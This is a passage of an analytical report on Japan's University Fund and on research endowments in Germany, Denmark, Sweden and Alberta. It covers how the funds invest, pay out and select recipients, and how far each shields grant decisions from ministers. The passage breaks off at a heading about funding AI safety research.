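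For now JST runs the fund well below the limit, because so much of the money is borrowed. In March 2026 it had 56.8% in bonds, 28.8% in shares and 13.9% in alternatives (private companies, property, infrastructure and some mixed funds). A year earlier, bonds had made up 65%.

### Who watches the investors

JST has 82 people working on the fund, 15 of them in a separate risk department. JST manages most of the bonds itself but must leave the choice of individual shares to outside managers. Under the guidelines, it may not use the money for any other policy aim. The Australian government now applies a looser rule to its pension fund, which it has steered towards national priority areas.

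An Investment Advisory Committee of up to five outside experts reviews JST's main plans and monitors the results. Its chair, Hiroshi Nakaso, is a former deputy governor of the Bank of Japan. The education minister appoints the members for two-year terms. The law governing JST, MEXT's *国立研究開発法人科学技術振興機構法* (2022), bars most government employees from serving on the committee, as well as senior officers of financial firms that have close dealings with JST. The minister also approves JST's investment policy and can order changes if it stops being safe, efficient or consistent with the guidelines.

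JST publishes the fund's actual holdings each year but keeps its long-term target portfolio secret to avoid moving markets. It releases the committee's minutes after seven years. Outsiders can therefore check the fund's performance but not whether JST is keeping to its plan.

### From profit to grants

The fund may pay out at most ¥300 billion a year in 2021–22 prices, a cap that had risen to ¥329.7 billion by fiscal 2025. Within that cap, the amount it can use depends on its accounting profit. This is interest, dividends and gains on assets it has sold, minus costs (including interest on the loans) and losses on sales. A rise in the price of shares it still holds does not count.

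JST first uses any profit to cover losses carried forward from earlier years. The rest can go to grants or into a buffer of up to ¥600 billion, enough for two years of full grants. Until the buffer is full, the government limits each year's grants to about a third of the sum of the buffer and the new profit. If the fund made no profit for the next two years, the other two-thirds would cover grants of the same size in both years. Ministries meet each year to set the total for grants, taking account of the fund's finances.

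MEXT's *財政制度等審議会 財政投融資分科会 説明資料（大学ファンド）* (2026), another presentation to the finance ministry's panel, describes the latest complete round, in which profit from fiscal 2024 funded grants approved in fiscal 2025.

| Step | ¥ billion |
|---|---|
| Buffer brought forward | 152.7 |
| Profit for fiscal 2024 | 256.0 |
| Total available | 408.7 |
| Most that could go to grants (one-third) | 136.2 |
| Grants approved | 46.6 |
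| Left in the buffer | 362.1 |

The government approved only about a third of what the rule allowed. Tohoku University and the Institute of Science Tokyo, the only two universities that had qualified for long-term money, received ¥16.9 billion and ¥12.4 billion respectively. Another ¥16.8 billion went to support for doctoral students, and the remaining ¥0.4 billion went to a program to bring in young researchers from abroad.

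The fund made a profit of ¥315.8 billion in fiscal 2025. Adding this to the buffer gives ¥677.9 billion, so the ceiling for the next round is ¥226 billion. If the government approves less than ¥78 billion in grants, the buffer will reach its ¥600 billion limit. The one-third rule would then no longer apply, and grants could rise towards the full ceiling if profits were high enough. Japan would have to choose between adding universities to the program and giving larger grants to those already in it.

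Profits beyond what the grants and the buffer need stay in the fund as extra capital, but JST needs the minister's approval to keep them at the end of each multi-year plan. It must return any profits it isn't allowed to keep to the treasury. The current plan ends in March 2027.

### Results since 2022

The table covers the fund's first four full financial years, each ending in the following March. The returns are before costs.

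| Fiscal year | Market gain or loss (¥bn) | Rate of return | Accounting profit (¥bn) | Ceiling for the next grants (¥bn) | Grants then approved (¥bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −60.4 | −2.2% | 74.2 | Grants had not begun | – |
| 2023 | 993.4 | 10.0% | 116.7 | about 62 | 32.1 |
| 2024 | 188.2 | 1.7% | 256.0 | 136.2 | 46.6 |
| 2025 | 1,182.2 | 10.7% | 315.8 | 226.0 | Not decided by July 2026 |

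The ¥62 billion for 2023 comes from applying the one-third rule to the profits up to that point, after deducting a ¥6.1 billion loss in March 2022, the fund's first month.

The fund lost money in its first full year because share prices were falling worldwide and central banks were quickly raising interest rates, which lowered the prices of the bonds it had just bought. It returned to profit in fiscal 2023. Jiji Press' *大学ファンド、収益プラスに 卓越大支援「財源確保」* (2024) reported that JST attributed the recovery to rising share prices worldwide.

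In fiscal 2025, shares returned 27.2% and earned ¥761 billion, almost two-thirds of the total gain. Bonds and alternatives earned about ¥210 billion each. A weaker yen also helped, because about 88% of the fund is in foreign currencies and JST protects less than half of that against exchange-rate changes.

JST's caution lowered the fund's return that year. The reference portfolio returned 21.8% in yen, or 9.9% with full protection against currency movements. With the same partial protection as the fund's foreign assets, it would have returned roughly 17%, compared with the fund's 10.7%. That difference is worth about ¥700 billion, nearly nine times all the grants the fund has paid. But the same caution would reduce the fund's losses in a year when shares fell.

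The market results and the accounting profits often move in different directions. In fiscal 2022 the fund lost ¥60.4 billion on the market and still reported a profit, because it had received interest and dividends and had not sold most of the investments that had fallen. In fiscal 2025 the market gain was nearly four times the profit:

Market gain (¥1,182 billion) − costs (¥17 billion) = profit (¥316 billion) + increase in unrealised gains (¥849 billion)

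Interest and dividends came to ¥341.5 billion that year, slightly more than the fund's total profit, so it could pay its grants without relying on well-timed share sales. By March 2026 it also had ¥1.5 trillion of unrealised gains, some of which JST could turn into distributable profit by selling assets.

This gives JST some control over how much money is available for grants. It also means a fall in the market doesn't immediately reduce the ceiling, so the payout is steadier than the Australian fund's ceiling. However, the Japanese fund may keep reporting profits for some time while its capital shrinks.

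### The risk of borrowed money

Critics worry that a fund financed by debt will have to cut its grants or sell investments at low prices when markets fall, because it must still pay its lender. The most immediate danger is the interest bill. 谷口 (Taniguchi, 2026), in *大学ファンド、2025年度最高益でも次の試練は「金利」か*, a report for the research institute of the insurer Dai-ichi Life, estimates that the fund now pays about ¥11.6 billion a year in interest. If all the fund's loans reset to 2.0%, the rate on similar new loans in July 2026, interest would cost ¥178 billion a year.

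The extra ¥166 billion would have cut the profit for fiscal 2025 by more than half. The change may come quickly, since the five-year terms on all seven loans end between March 2027 and March 2028. Taniguchi notes that higher rates also raise the income from newly bought bonds, so the fund's finances depend on the margin between its returns and its borrowing costs. The margin looks comfortable now, because the fund's largest bond holdings are US government bonds, most of them paying more than 4%. But the loans are in yen, and if foreign currencies lost 10% against the yen, the fund would lose about ¥630 billion on the assets it has not hedged.

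JST is less likely to be forced to sell investments in the next fifteen years. Banks can often demand repayment when a borrower's investments fall in value, but the guidelines only require JST to check monthly whether the fund is worth less than its loans and to report to ministers if it is. Even with loan interest at 2%, last year's interest and dividends would have covered the loan interest, running costs and grants, with about ¥110 billion left over. They would not have covered grants at the full ¥330 billion, so the risk of having to sell will grow with the program.

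Cuts to grants are a more realistic danger, because the buffer may not be available in a severe crash. JST can draw on it only if the fund's losses, including unrealised ones, are smaller than its other capital. On the March 2026 figures, JST could not use the buffer if the fund fell by about ¥2.6 trillion, or 21%. The fund would lose about that much if its shares and alternatives halved in value while its bonds held steady. If it held 65% in shares, as the reference portfolio does, it would lose about a third of its value when shares halved, so the fund needs much more capital of its own before it takes that much risk.

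The government replies that the fund has twenty years to build up that capital before it repays any principal. The fund plans to keep part of each year's profit, spread its investments around the world, and hold them through downturns. If realised losses exceed the government's original contribution for three years in a row, ministers will consider overhauling the program.

Under the guidelines, the fund's own capital, excluding the buffer, should equal at least 2.33 times the risk limit by the time repayments begin, with both measured as a share of assets. If returns were normally distributed, a loss large enough to use up that capital would occur about once in a hundred years. With an illustrative risk limit of 12%, the fund would need capital worth 28% of its assets. In March 2026 it had about 24%, most of it from market gains that could reverse. Once the fund meets the target, the government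 may take back any of its original contribution that the fund no longer needs, which would reduce the fund's capital.

The repayments will come to about ¥444 billion a year, more than nine times the grants approved in fiscal 2025. If the fund earned exactly its 4.99% target after costs and paid out 3% a year until March 2042, it would then hold about ¥16.8 trillion and earn about ¥840 billion a year. Grants at the full ceiling would cost about ¥450 billion, leaving ¥390 billion towards the repayment. The fund would have to take the other ¥50 billion or so from its capital. A fund of that size could manage this, but its capital would stop keeping up with inflation.

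That calculation depends on the fund meeting its target for sixteen years. Its return has averaged about 4.8% a year before costs since March 2022, which is close to the target, but the fund has had almost no interest to pay in that time. If it falls short, the government could give it longer to repay, since the lender is the Ministry of Finance. The universities would then keep their grants, and taxpayers would bear more of the risk.

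## How does Japan choose the universities that receive the money?

Most of the University Fund's grants go to whole universities, and each university decides which research to support. To receive one of these grants, a university needs the education minister to designate it a University for International Research Excellence and approve its plan, which can last up to 25 years.

### From application to first payment

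A law that took effect in November 2022 created the status. MEXT, the education ministry, describes a process with six main steps:

1. The university applies with a draft plan for its research, finances and management.
2. An expert panel, called the Advisory Board, studies the application, consults reviewers in Japan and abroad, interviews the university's leaders and visits the campuses of some applicants.
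3. A promising applicant improves its plan in discussion with the panel, which can take a year.
4. Two government science councils give their opinions. One belongs to the Cabinet Office and the other to the education ministry.
5. The education minister certifies the university.
6. The minister approves its plan, and payments can begin.

The education ministry set up the panel and acts as its secretariat. In July 2026 the panel had 11 members, some drawn from the two science councils. They included former heads of the University of Oxford and the National University of Singapore, along with Japanese scientists and business leaders. Another member, Hideo Ohno, was president of Tohoku University when it applied in the first round, and still advised the university. He therefore has a conflict of interest when the panel reviews Tohoku's progress, and arguably when it judges a rival.

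The law requires the minister to consult the two councils before certifying a university, much as an Australian health minister must consider the Advisory Board's Priorities. So far the minister has certified every university the panel recommended, and no others.

The panel requires a university to have the capacity for internationally outstanding research, an ambitious but workable financial strategy, and independent and accountable management. It also considers the university's commitment to change as well as its record. This gives the panel influence over how a university organises itself before it receives any money.

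### The first round

Ten universities applied in the first round, eight national and two private. The panel narrowed the field to Tohoku, Tokyo and Kyoto, and in September 2023 it put forward Tohoku alone. In its published assessment, the panel found that Tokyo's plans to change its organisation lacked scale and speed. It wanted Kyoto to clarify who would hold responsibility and authority in the university's proposed new structure.

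Tokyo and Kyoto are Japan's two most prestigious universities, so reputation clearly wasn't enough. Tohoku had promised a more radical change. In Japan, a senior professor customarily heads each laboratory, with junior staff working under them, but Tohoku proposed to let associate and assistant professors lead their own research groups.

The panel still had doubts about Tohoku. According to Times Higher Education's *Tohoku alone to advance in Japan’s ¥10 trillion excellence scheme* (2023), the panel asked the university to lower its target of increasing its funding tenfold from ¥8.6 billion in 25 years. That would have required growth of nearly 10% a year. The panel also wanted more international work in the humanities and social sciences.

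Tohoku revised its plan, and the panel approved the new version in June 2024. The minister certified the university on 8 November, after a change in university law took effect, and approved its plan on 24 December.

### The second round

Eight universities applied in the second round, which closed in May 2025. The panel interviewed all eight and visited six. That December it recommended the Institute of Science Tokyo, which the government had created in 2024 by merging a technical university with a medical one. The institute had promised to bring its engineers and medical researchers closer together.

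The panel named Kyoto as a candidate but gave the university up to a year to improve its plan. Kyoto's intention to replace its small, professor-led laboratories with about 20 departments was a key factor in the decision, according to News On Japan's *Kyoto University to Be Certified as International University for Research Excellence*. The plan also gives strategic decisions to the president, a provost (the chief academic officer) and a chief financial officer, which partly answers the panel's 2023 objection. The panel will monitor Kyoto especially closely in the second and third years.

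| University | Certified | Plan approved | First-year payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku | 8 November 2024 | 24 December 2024 | ¥15.4 billion |
| Institute of Science Tokyo | 23 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | ¥12.4 billion |
| Kyoto | 31 July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | About ¥20 billion |
| Tokyo | Under review | – | – |

The University of Tokyo has waited longest. In December 2025 the ministry extended its review of the university's application by up to a year because of a series of issues, including bribery, according to Jiji Press' *Ministry OKs Institute of Science Tokyo's Enhancement Plan* (2026). This was a legitimate reason for delay, since good management is one of the three tests. The extension expires in the second half of December 2026, and at the end of October the university was still treating the outcome as open. The ministry will consider the outcome when deciding whether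 to hold a third round.

### The payment formula

The size of a university's grant depends on how much money it raises from other sources. The Science News' *Tohoku University recognized as a University for International Research Excellence* (2024) describes the rule for Tohoku, which amounts to:

Yearly grant = average outside income over five years, excluding public money + later growth in the university's own funds

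The second part starts in fiscal 2027, when the government will match the growth in Tohoku's own funds in fiscal 2025. If Tohoku's own funds grow by ¥1 billion, its grant should rise by about the same amount two years later.

Under this formula, the ministry expected Tohoku to receive about ¥10 billion in its first year. The university received ¥15.4 billion, according to Tohoku University's *UREX-Tohoku Project*, and ¥16.9 billion in the following round. The ministry expected the yearly amount to pass ¥20 billion within a few years.

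The government wants universities to build their own endowments, and matching encourages them to find other supporters. But it also gives the most money to universities that already raise the most elsewhere. A university with strong engineering and medical faculties can sell research to companies much more easily than one known for history or pure mathematics, and the formula widens that advantage.

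### Why the universities receive so much less than planned

In 2023 the government expected the fund to provide about ¥280 billion a year to universities and ¥20 billion to students. In the fiscal 2025 round, the two certified universities received ¥29.3 billion, about a tenth of the amount planned for universities. Kyoto's first payment would bring the yearly total to about ¥49 billion, less than a fifth of that amount.

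Low returns are only a small part of the explanation, because the government has approved much less than the fund's rules allowed.

The payments are small mainly because few universities have qualified and the formula limits what each receives. At ¥20 billion each, 14 universities would be needed to use ¥280 billion a year, but the ministry intends to certify only "several". If it certified five, each would have to receive ¥56 billion, more than three times Tohoku's latest grant. The formula would produce such sums only if their outside income grew enormously.

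The slow start was also deliberate. The ministry certifies universities in stages and considers the fund's performance, so that it doesn't promise 25 years of support based on one or two good years. This is sensible for a fund that has borrowed most of its capital, but it made the ¥280 billion a poor guide to what universities would receive in the first few years.

### What a university must change

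A certified university must increase its finances by 3% a year, mainly with private money, according to Takahiro Ueyama, a Cabinet Office adviser who sits on the panel (日本時事新聞, *「産業競争力・研究力中核大学」の制度案、文科・経産WGが整理 5年ごとに継続審査*, 2026). At that rate, a university's finances would roughly double over a 25-year plan, far below Tohoku's original tenfold target.

Tohoku also had to set up a new governing body, the Management Policy Council, under a law that parliament amended in December 2023. The council oversees the university's progress towards its goals, and the university appointed Tetsuro Higashi, former chief executive of the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, to lead it. The university's president, provost and chief financial officer are members, along with outside experts from universities and industry. By law, the education minister must approve the members of these councils before the president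 appoints them.

Tohoku's most far-reaching changes are to hiring. It plans to reorganise the roughly 830 laboratories it had in 2023 into 1,500 independent research units by the tenth year and 1,800 by the eighteenth, according to The Science News' *Tohoku University shortlisted as only candidate for 'University for International Research Excellence'* (2023). The whole university will adopt a tenure track, in which researchers start on a trial contract and get a permanent post if their work is good enough. Tohoku also wants about 1,100 more specialist staff for tasks such as handling patents and working with companies, so that researchers have more time for research.

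Some of these reforms are expensive. Tohoku has said it will spend ¥30 billion over five years to hire about 500 people, or about ¥60 million per person. The Institute of Science Tokyo's president, Naoto Otake, intends to spend 80% of its grant on people, including students.

The ministry checks each university's progress every year. The panel carries out a fuller review every six to ten years, and the result determines whether support continues. For Tohoku these reviews come after 10, 18 and 25 years.

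### Political influence over universities

These conditions leave ministers little reason to interfere in individual grants, but they give the government more influence over how universities are run. The two kinds of intervention are hard to compare, because blocking a history project harms one team and provokes an obvious complaint, while requiring a new governing council as a condition of funding can affect thousands of staff but has the university's formal agreement.

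Akiyoshi Yonezawa, a higher education expert at Tohoku University, told Times Higher Education in 2023 that the panel was calling for a "drastic change in organisational culture". He expected this to challenge the tradition that faculties govern themselves. But that tradition also protects senior professors, and an assistant professor who gains an independent laboratory may well feel freer under the new system.

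Seizelet (2026), in *La réforme de l’enseignement supérieur au Japon*, calls the scheme Japan's most ambitious university reform since 2004, when national universities became separate legal bodies. That reform was supposed to give them more autonomy, but Seizelet lists repeated interference by the ministry among its results. Critics said a later program to make universities more international created a two-tier system and paid less than the government had planned.

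Critics could make the same complaints about the University Fund. In the fiscal 2025 round, two universities received 63% of the money. The ministry argues that only a few universities could compete with the best in the world, and that spreading the money would help none of them enough. This is plausible if large, secure grants produce better research than many small ones, but Tohoku has been following its plan for less than two years, which is too short to tell.

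"We won't interfere, and plan to leave the details to the university," a ministry official told The Science News in 2024. The ministry says it will judge each university mostly by indicators the university chose, and will keep paying if it finds no particular problems. But it can also add its own indicators. A university that has hired hundreds of people based on a 25-year plan would find it difficult to refuse even an informal request from the ministry.

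The scheme affected how the University of Tokyo chose its next president, even though the university has not yet received any money from it. The selection council asked all eight candidates at interview to explain their financial priorities both with and without the status. It also discussed whether candidates could carry out the plan if Tokyo succeeded.

In September 2026 the council chose Yuko Fujigaki as president, although Takao Someya had beaten her by 1,107 votes to 553 in an advisory ballot of staff. On 20 October the ministry asked the university to examine how it had made the decision, according to 日本時事新聞's *東大の次期総長選考、学内投票1位と異なる藤垣氏を選んだ経緯を公表* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Call for review of appointment of Tokyo’s first female president* (2026) describes the ministry's intervention as unprecedented.

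There is no evidence that the ministry connected this request to Tokyo's application. It had other reasons to ask, because some staff had already put questions to the selection council and the education minister formally appoints the presidents of national universities. But the university could hardly ignore that the same ministry was then deciding whether to give it perhaps decades of funding, even if nobody mentioned the application.

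### Doctoral students and the 2025 exception

The fund also supports doctoral students through a program called SPRING, which doesn't require their universities to have the special status. In the fiscal 2025 round, SPRING received 84% of the ¥20 billion a year the government originally planned. By contrast, universities have received only a small part of the money intended for them.

Until 2025, the rules allowed only certified universities and SPRING to receive the fund's returns. Then the Trump administration suspended subsidies to Harvard and restricted foreign researchers, and several governments began competing for scientists who might leave the United States. On 4 June, Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, told ministers to respond urgently. A month later, The Science News' *Government announces 100-billion-yen policy package for international brain circulation* (2025) reported that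 the government would change the rules in August so that it could spend several billion yen of the returns on recruiting young researchers. Universities and research institutes without certification could also apply.

The government approved only ¥0.4 billion for the new program in the fiscal 2025 round. The Science News estimates that one researcher with a salary of ¥30 million, three postdoctoral staff and equipment costs about ¥100 million a year. At that rate, the money would have supported about four such researchers for a year. The government described the use of the fund as a special exception and said the regular budget would pay for the program from the following year.

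The new purpose is hard to object to because it is close to the fund's original one. The speed of the change is more worrying, since the government took about two months to go from a prime minister's instruction to a new use for the returns. JST is not allowed to pursue other policy aims when it invests, but the government can evidently widen what the profits pay for. Because far more money is available than the certified universities are due to receive, later ministers may be tempted to find other uses for it.

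### How the two countries' ministers use their power

Japan's education minister certifies a university, which then chooses its own research, so it would be hard for the minister to use the University Fund to direct money to a particular disease or a favoured researcher. Australia's health minister, by contrast, can choose a disease, open a grant round on it and decide who may apply.

This may not remain true of Japanese research policy as a whole. The education and industry ministries are designing a separate scheme to select universities in fields that matter to industry, such as AI and semiconductors, with a review perhaps every five years. Ueyama argues that it would be a mistake to treat that scheme and the University Fund as parts of the same framework. The ministries have not yet decided how many universities to support or how much to give them.

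Japan's method is also easier to monitor than Australia's. The Australian fund awards hundreds of grants a year, while Japan's ministers have certified three universities since the scheme began, each after a public recommendation from the panel. But a mistake in Japan could last much longer, because the first full review of a university may come ten years after its plan starts. An Australian researcher who misses one grant can apply in another round, whereas a scientist at an uncertified Japanese university can't apply directly for the long-term money, and the ministry hasn't promised the university another chance.

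## Have other publicly endowed research foundations kept ministers out of grant decisions?

Australia keeps its research endowment in government accounts, and Japan keeps its in a public agency. Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the Canadian province of Alberta set up separate foundations with their own boards. None of the sources discussed here describes a minister picking an individual grant at any of these foundations, but ministers have had influence in other ways, mostly by choosing board members.

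| | Volkswagen Foundation (Germany) | Danish National Research Foundation | Swedish wage-earner foundations | Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1962 (1961 in some accounts) | 1991 | 1993–94 | 1980 |
| Source of capital | Sale of Volkswagen shares, DM 1 billion | Treasury, DKK 2 billion, then DKK 6.2 billion in top-ups | Abolished wage-earner funds, SEK 14.4 billion for the five largest | Money meant for the province's oil fund, C$300 million |
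| Board | Federal government names half, Lower Saxony half | Research minister formally appoints it, mostly from research bodies' nominees | Mostly self-renewing at first; wholly government-appointed from 1997; 2010 bill to cut this to one or two seats | Trustees of a body legally separate from the Crown |
| Who approves grants | The foundation | The foundation | The foundations, after expert review | The foundation |
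| Capital | Meant to keep its real value | Spent down, to last until 2036 | Most may spend it | Original sum intact in 2005 |
| When the government changed | Two governments share appointments | Both sides of politics topped it up | New government took over the boards | Same party stayed in power, but replaced the foundation in 2010 |

### Sweden's self-renewing boards

In the 1970s Swedish trade unions proposed that companies transfer part of their profits, as shares, to union-controlled funds. The Social Democrats passed a much weaker version, the wage-earner funds, in 1983. A centre-right government took office in 1991, then abolished the funds and put most of the money into research. It created two research foundations in December 1993 and five more in June 1994, three months before an election.

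Eklund (2019), in *Stiftelserna ett kvartssekel*, says that ministers chose the legal form of a foundation partly to stop the Social Democrats from reversing the decision. Eklund wrote this history at the foundations' request and had sat on two of their boards as a government appointee. But parliament's education committee (Utbildningsutskottet) gave a similar account in *Statliga stiftelser* (1996), saying that the founders wanted neither parliament nor the government to keep any control over the capital. The government appointed the first boards. After that, each board was to choose most of its successors, and the government would name just one member.

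This protected the foundations from later ministers, but not from the ministers who set them up, whose appointees would go on choosing their own replacements, perhaps for decades. The Social Democrats won the 1994 election and called the arrangement undemocratic, a fair objection given how much public money the boards controlled.

The new education minister, Carl Tham, tried persuasion first. In 1994 the government asked the seven research foundations in writing to apply for a change in how they renewed their boards, but none would, according to Läkartidningen (1996), a Swedish medical journal. They also refused to set aside money for work that the state's own research agencies supported, saying this would breach their statutes. An Australian health minister doesn't need this kind of consent to direct MRFF money to a new topic.

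The government then changed the law. Sweden's general rules required a foundation's board to apply for any change to its statutes and to have a reason, such as changed circumstances. From January 1997, the government could rewrite the statutes of state-created foundations without the board's agreement, though it still couldn't change a foundation's purpose or the details of its daily management. It used the new power to appoint and dismiss every board member. Eklund recalls that it took only some of the seats, but the Swedish Government's *Ökad frihet för vissa stiftelser som finansierar forskning* (2010), a bill to undo the change, says it took them all.

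### What the Swedish government wanted from the boards

Besides democratic control, the government wanted to coordinate the foundations' grants with other state spending, which it said would free money for new projects or improve the budget. It came close to saying that the foundations would replace ordinary research funding, although their founders had meant them to pay for work beyond it. The state was short of money at the time. The Swedish Research Council's *Reformer inom forskning och forskarutbildning 1990–2025* (2026) records general cuts to university research grants and to the research councils in the 1995/96, 1997 and 1998 budgets.

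The clearest example of diverted money comes from STINT, the foundation for international cooperation in higher education. Eklund reports that the finance ministry, against the education ministry's wishes, made STINT help pay for an EU research program, which left less for its own work. By 2019 STINT was the only one of the five large foundations with less capital than it started with.

Tham also wanted more research money for small and medium-sized universities. The Knowledge Foundation, another of the seven, later became the largest outside funder of research at most of these universities. Its *Statutes* page suggests that such research was part of its mission from the start, so this may not have been the new boards' doing.

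Opponents of the 1996 bill had expected worse. Six members of the education committee, from three parties, warned that a government able to replace a whole board could in practice set aside a foundation's purpose without formally changing it. The Centre Party wanted to limit ministers to a third of the board seats. One of its speakers told the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, that research policy would suffer if each new government reversed the last one's decisions.

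Little evidence suggests that the boards abandoned the foundations' purposes. The foundations' statutes give two royal academies, one for science and one for engineering, the right to review their work. Eklund says most of these reviews found that the foundations had followed their statutes and their grants had produced good results, though the reviewers tended to be cautious. Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, found that five of the foundations had followed their own rules when investing.

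But government appointments didn't guarantee careful spending either. By 2009 the government had controlled appointments to the board of the largest foundation, which funds strategic research, for twelve years. That year the foundation held an expensive party for its fifteenth anniversary. The press found out, the chair resigned, and the academies criticised the foundation's marketing.

### A second reversal

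In March 2010 another centre-right government proposed giving up most of the seats. It had the votes in parliament to do so. It would keep two on most boards, and one at a small institute in Lund. The strategic research foundation would have ten members:

- two named by the government
- two proposed by the heads of four state research agencies
- two proposed by universities
- three proposed by the two royal academies
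- one chosen by the outgoing board

The outgoing board would formally appoint all members except the two appointed by the government. This was meant to give researchers more influence, but Stockholm University pointed out that the government also appoints the heads of the research agencies. On a strict view, ministers would still have direct or indirect influence over four of the ten seats.

Several foundations and Riksrevisionen also objected that the academies would be nominating people to boards whose work they reviewed. The government replied that the academies could keep the two jobs separate. Riksrevisionen opposed the whole plan, arguing that the state would know less about what happened to large public fortunes. The government answered that the foundations had to follow the same public-access rules as state agencies. That is a good answer on secrecy, and it shows that the public can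 keep its right to see the records when a government gives up its board seats.

Not all the foundations wanted ministers to withdraw completely. In its *Remissvar på promemorian Utseende av styrelseledamöter i forskningsstiftelser som bildats med löntagarfondsmedel*, a reply to the draft plan, the strategic research foundation asked the government to keep appointing its chair. Other critics of the draft thought it would be hard to find a chair among people who had agreed only to be ordinary members, because chairing takes much more time.

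### Fifteen years' money that lasted longer

Swedish ministers in the early 1990s expected the first foundations to spend their capital over about fifteen years. Most of the foundations may do this, though the one that supports research on the Baltic region must keep its original capital. By spring 2019 the five largest had paid out SEK 33.4 billion and still held about SEK 30 billion, which was twice their starting capital, while consumer prices had risen by about a third. (Eklund gives a total of 30.6 billion for their remaining capital, but his figures for the five add up to 29.6 billion.)

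They were lucky. With equal annual payouts, they would have needed returns of roughly 10% a year to finish with that much. At the MRFF's average return of 5.3%, the same payouts would have used up the capital in about sixteen years, close to the original plan.

An older Swedish foundation, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, had a worse start. The central bank endowed it with SEK 250 million in the 1960s, and rules kept much of the money in low-yielding bonds. Although the foundation did not intend to spend its capital, inflation and costs eroded it during the 1970s, and the bank had to put in more in the 1980s.

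The Swedish Research Council's 2025 list of public research foundations includes five of the seven, leaving out STINT and the foundation for research on healthcare and allergies.

### Denmark's refills

The Danish National Research Foundation deliberately spends its capital. Parliament created it in 1991 with DKK 2 billion from the treasury to pay for basic research in any field. According to the foundation's *Investments* page, the government added DKK 3 billion in 2009, DKK 3 billion in 2015 and DKK 177.4 million in 2019. Bugdahn's *Dänemark* dates the first of these additions to 2008, perhaps because politicians agreed to it a year before the money arrived.

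The Danish National Research Foundation (DNRF) spends an average of about DKK 470 million a year, according to its publication *The DNRF's Objective*. At that rate, without investment returns, the original sum would have lasted just over four years and each of the large refills about six. A Liberal-led government agreed to the first refill and a Social Democrat-led one to the second, so the foundation has had support from both sides of Danish politics.

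Its main grants pay for Centers of Excellence, which run for six years and can be extended for four more. The current money should last until the end of 2036. A center that starts in 2027 could still be running after that, so the foundation has to commit most of its capital in 2026. Researchers who already have a center can plan years ahead whatever parliament does next, but those hoping to start one need parliament to add money again.

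A spend-down fund therefore protects existing grants better than it protects the organisation that makes them. One advantage is that parliament regularly gets a real choice about whether to continue, which critics of off-budget funds say is missing from a permanent endowment. Another is that the government doesn't have to set aside enough capital to cover grants from returns alone. To pay out DKK 470 million a year indefinitely at an illustrative real return of 3%, Denmark would have needed a fund of nearly DKK 16 billion, about twice what it has put in over 28 years.

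The disadvantage is that a minister can attach conditions to new money. The first two refills went into the general capital, but the 2019 payment was for a few research centers, the Pioneer Centers, run in partnership with private foundations. That payment was only about 2% of everything the government has contributed, and the centers may be excellent. But a government could use such payments to steer a foundation without interfering with its board, and a foundation close to running out of money would find it hard to refuse them.

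The Danish National Research Foundation says that its endowment secures its independence. The endowment means it doesn't have to argue for money every year, but, according to the foundation's *Legal* page, a government order regulates how it manages its funds. Although the research minister formally appoints the board, research bodies such as the universities and academies nominate most of its members, so Danish ministers have less control over the board than Swedish ministers had after 1997.

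### Germany's divided board

The German federal government and the state of Lower Saxony endowed the Volkswagen Foundation to support science, using money from the share sale that turned Volkswagen into a public company. The foundation's capital has grown from just over €0.5 billion to €4.1 billion (Volkswagen Foundation, 2025). German consumer prices rose roughly fivefold over the same period, so the capital has more than kept its buying power.

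The Volkswagen Foundation has not kept ministers out of its governance. Under its statutes, the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint seven of the 14 members of its supervisory board, which the Volkswagen Foundation (2024) calls its highest decision-making body. Lower Saxony's science minister, Falko Mohrs, became the board's chair in September 2024.

The protection comes from dividing the appointments between two governments, often run by different parties, so that neither can fill a majority of the seats alone. The statutes also direct both governments to consider a candidate's independence of opinion, though this is hard to enforce and evidently doesn't exclude a serving minister.

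The arrangement is weaker for one part of the money. The foundation also receives the profits on about 30 million Volkswagen shares that Lower Saxony owns, and must spend them on science and education in that state. zukunft.niedersachsen's *History & Financing* explains that the state science ministry recommends how to use this money and the trustees make the final decision. Mohrs therefore headed the ministry that made the recommendations while chairing the trustees who judged them. There is no evidence that Mohrs misused this position, but a conflict-of-interest rule would normally bar a researcher from a similar decision.

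### Alberta and the law behind the foundation

Alberta's cabinet wanted a medical research foundation that would work at arm's length from government. In 1980 the cabinet diverted C$300 million intended for the province's oil savings fund, according to Lampard's *The Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research*. The original bill, the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *The Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research Act* (1979), stated that the foundation was not an agent of the Crown, so it was not legally part of the government.

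The capital was in a separate endowment fund, which Alberta Finance (2005) included in its own annual report and valued at C$871 million in March 2005. That January the government had promised another C$500 million over three years, after a review by an international panel, according to Research Money's *Alberta increases support of health research with $500-M boost to AHFMR endowment*.

Five years later, on 1 January 2010, the foundation became Alberta Innovates – Health Solutions, a new provincial body. The same party had governed Alberta since before the foundation existed, so a new party taking power can't explain the change. A friendly government reorganising its agencies can end a foundation as effectively as the political opponents that supporters of public endowments often worry about.

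### How much a separate legal body protects

The Swedish foundations began with the strongest legal protection of the four, and it worked for a while. Their boards could refuse a minister's request because they owned the money and had statutes to follow. Tham needed more than two years and a new law to override them, and opponents could argue against the law openly in parliament. Even then, the government couldn't change the foundations' purposes.

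The MRFF is a government account, which gives much less protection than a separate legal entity because no board owns the money or can refuse to release it. But the Swedish and Alberta cases show that a legislature can take back much of what it has given such an entity, so separate legal status mainly makes interference slower and more public.

Control of the board can matter as much as control of the grants, because a board chooses programs, reviewers and senior staff. A minister who appoints all its members can expect broadly sympathetic decisions without asking for them. This influence is also hard to document. Criticism of the MRFF relied on lists of grants, invitations and announcements, but an appointee's agreement with the minister leaves no comparable record. The lack of recorded interference in these four places is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it appears.

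Four well-known foundations can't show how often the model works. Three of them still make grants, and strong share markets helped the Swedish ones last. Researchers are less likely to notice a foundation that lost its money early or that ministers quietly took over. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from the foundations themselves or from people connected to them.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government willing to give billions to an outside board may already have a political culture in which ministers leave grants to experts. If so, the same foundation might restrain ministers much less in a country without that habit. Sweden comes closest to a test, because the same foundations had boards chosen in different ways before and after 1997, but nobody cited here has compared the grants they made in the two periods.

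## Would an endowment suit public AI safety research?

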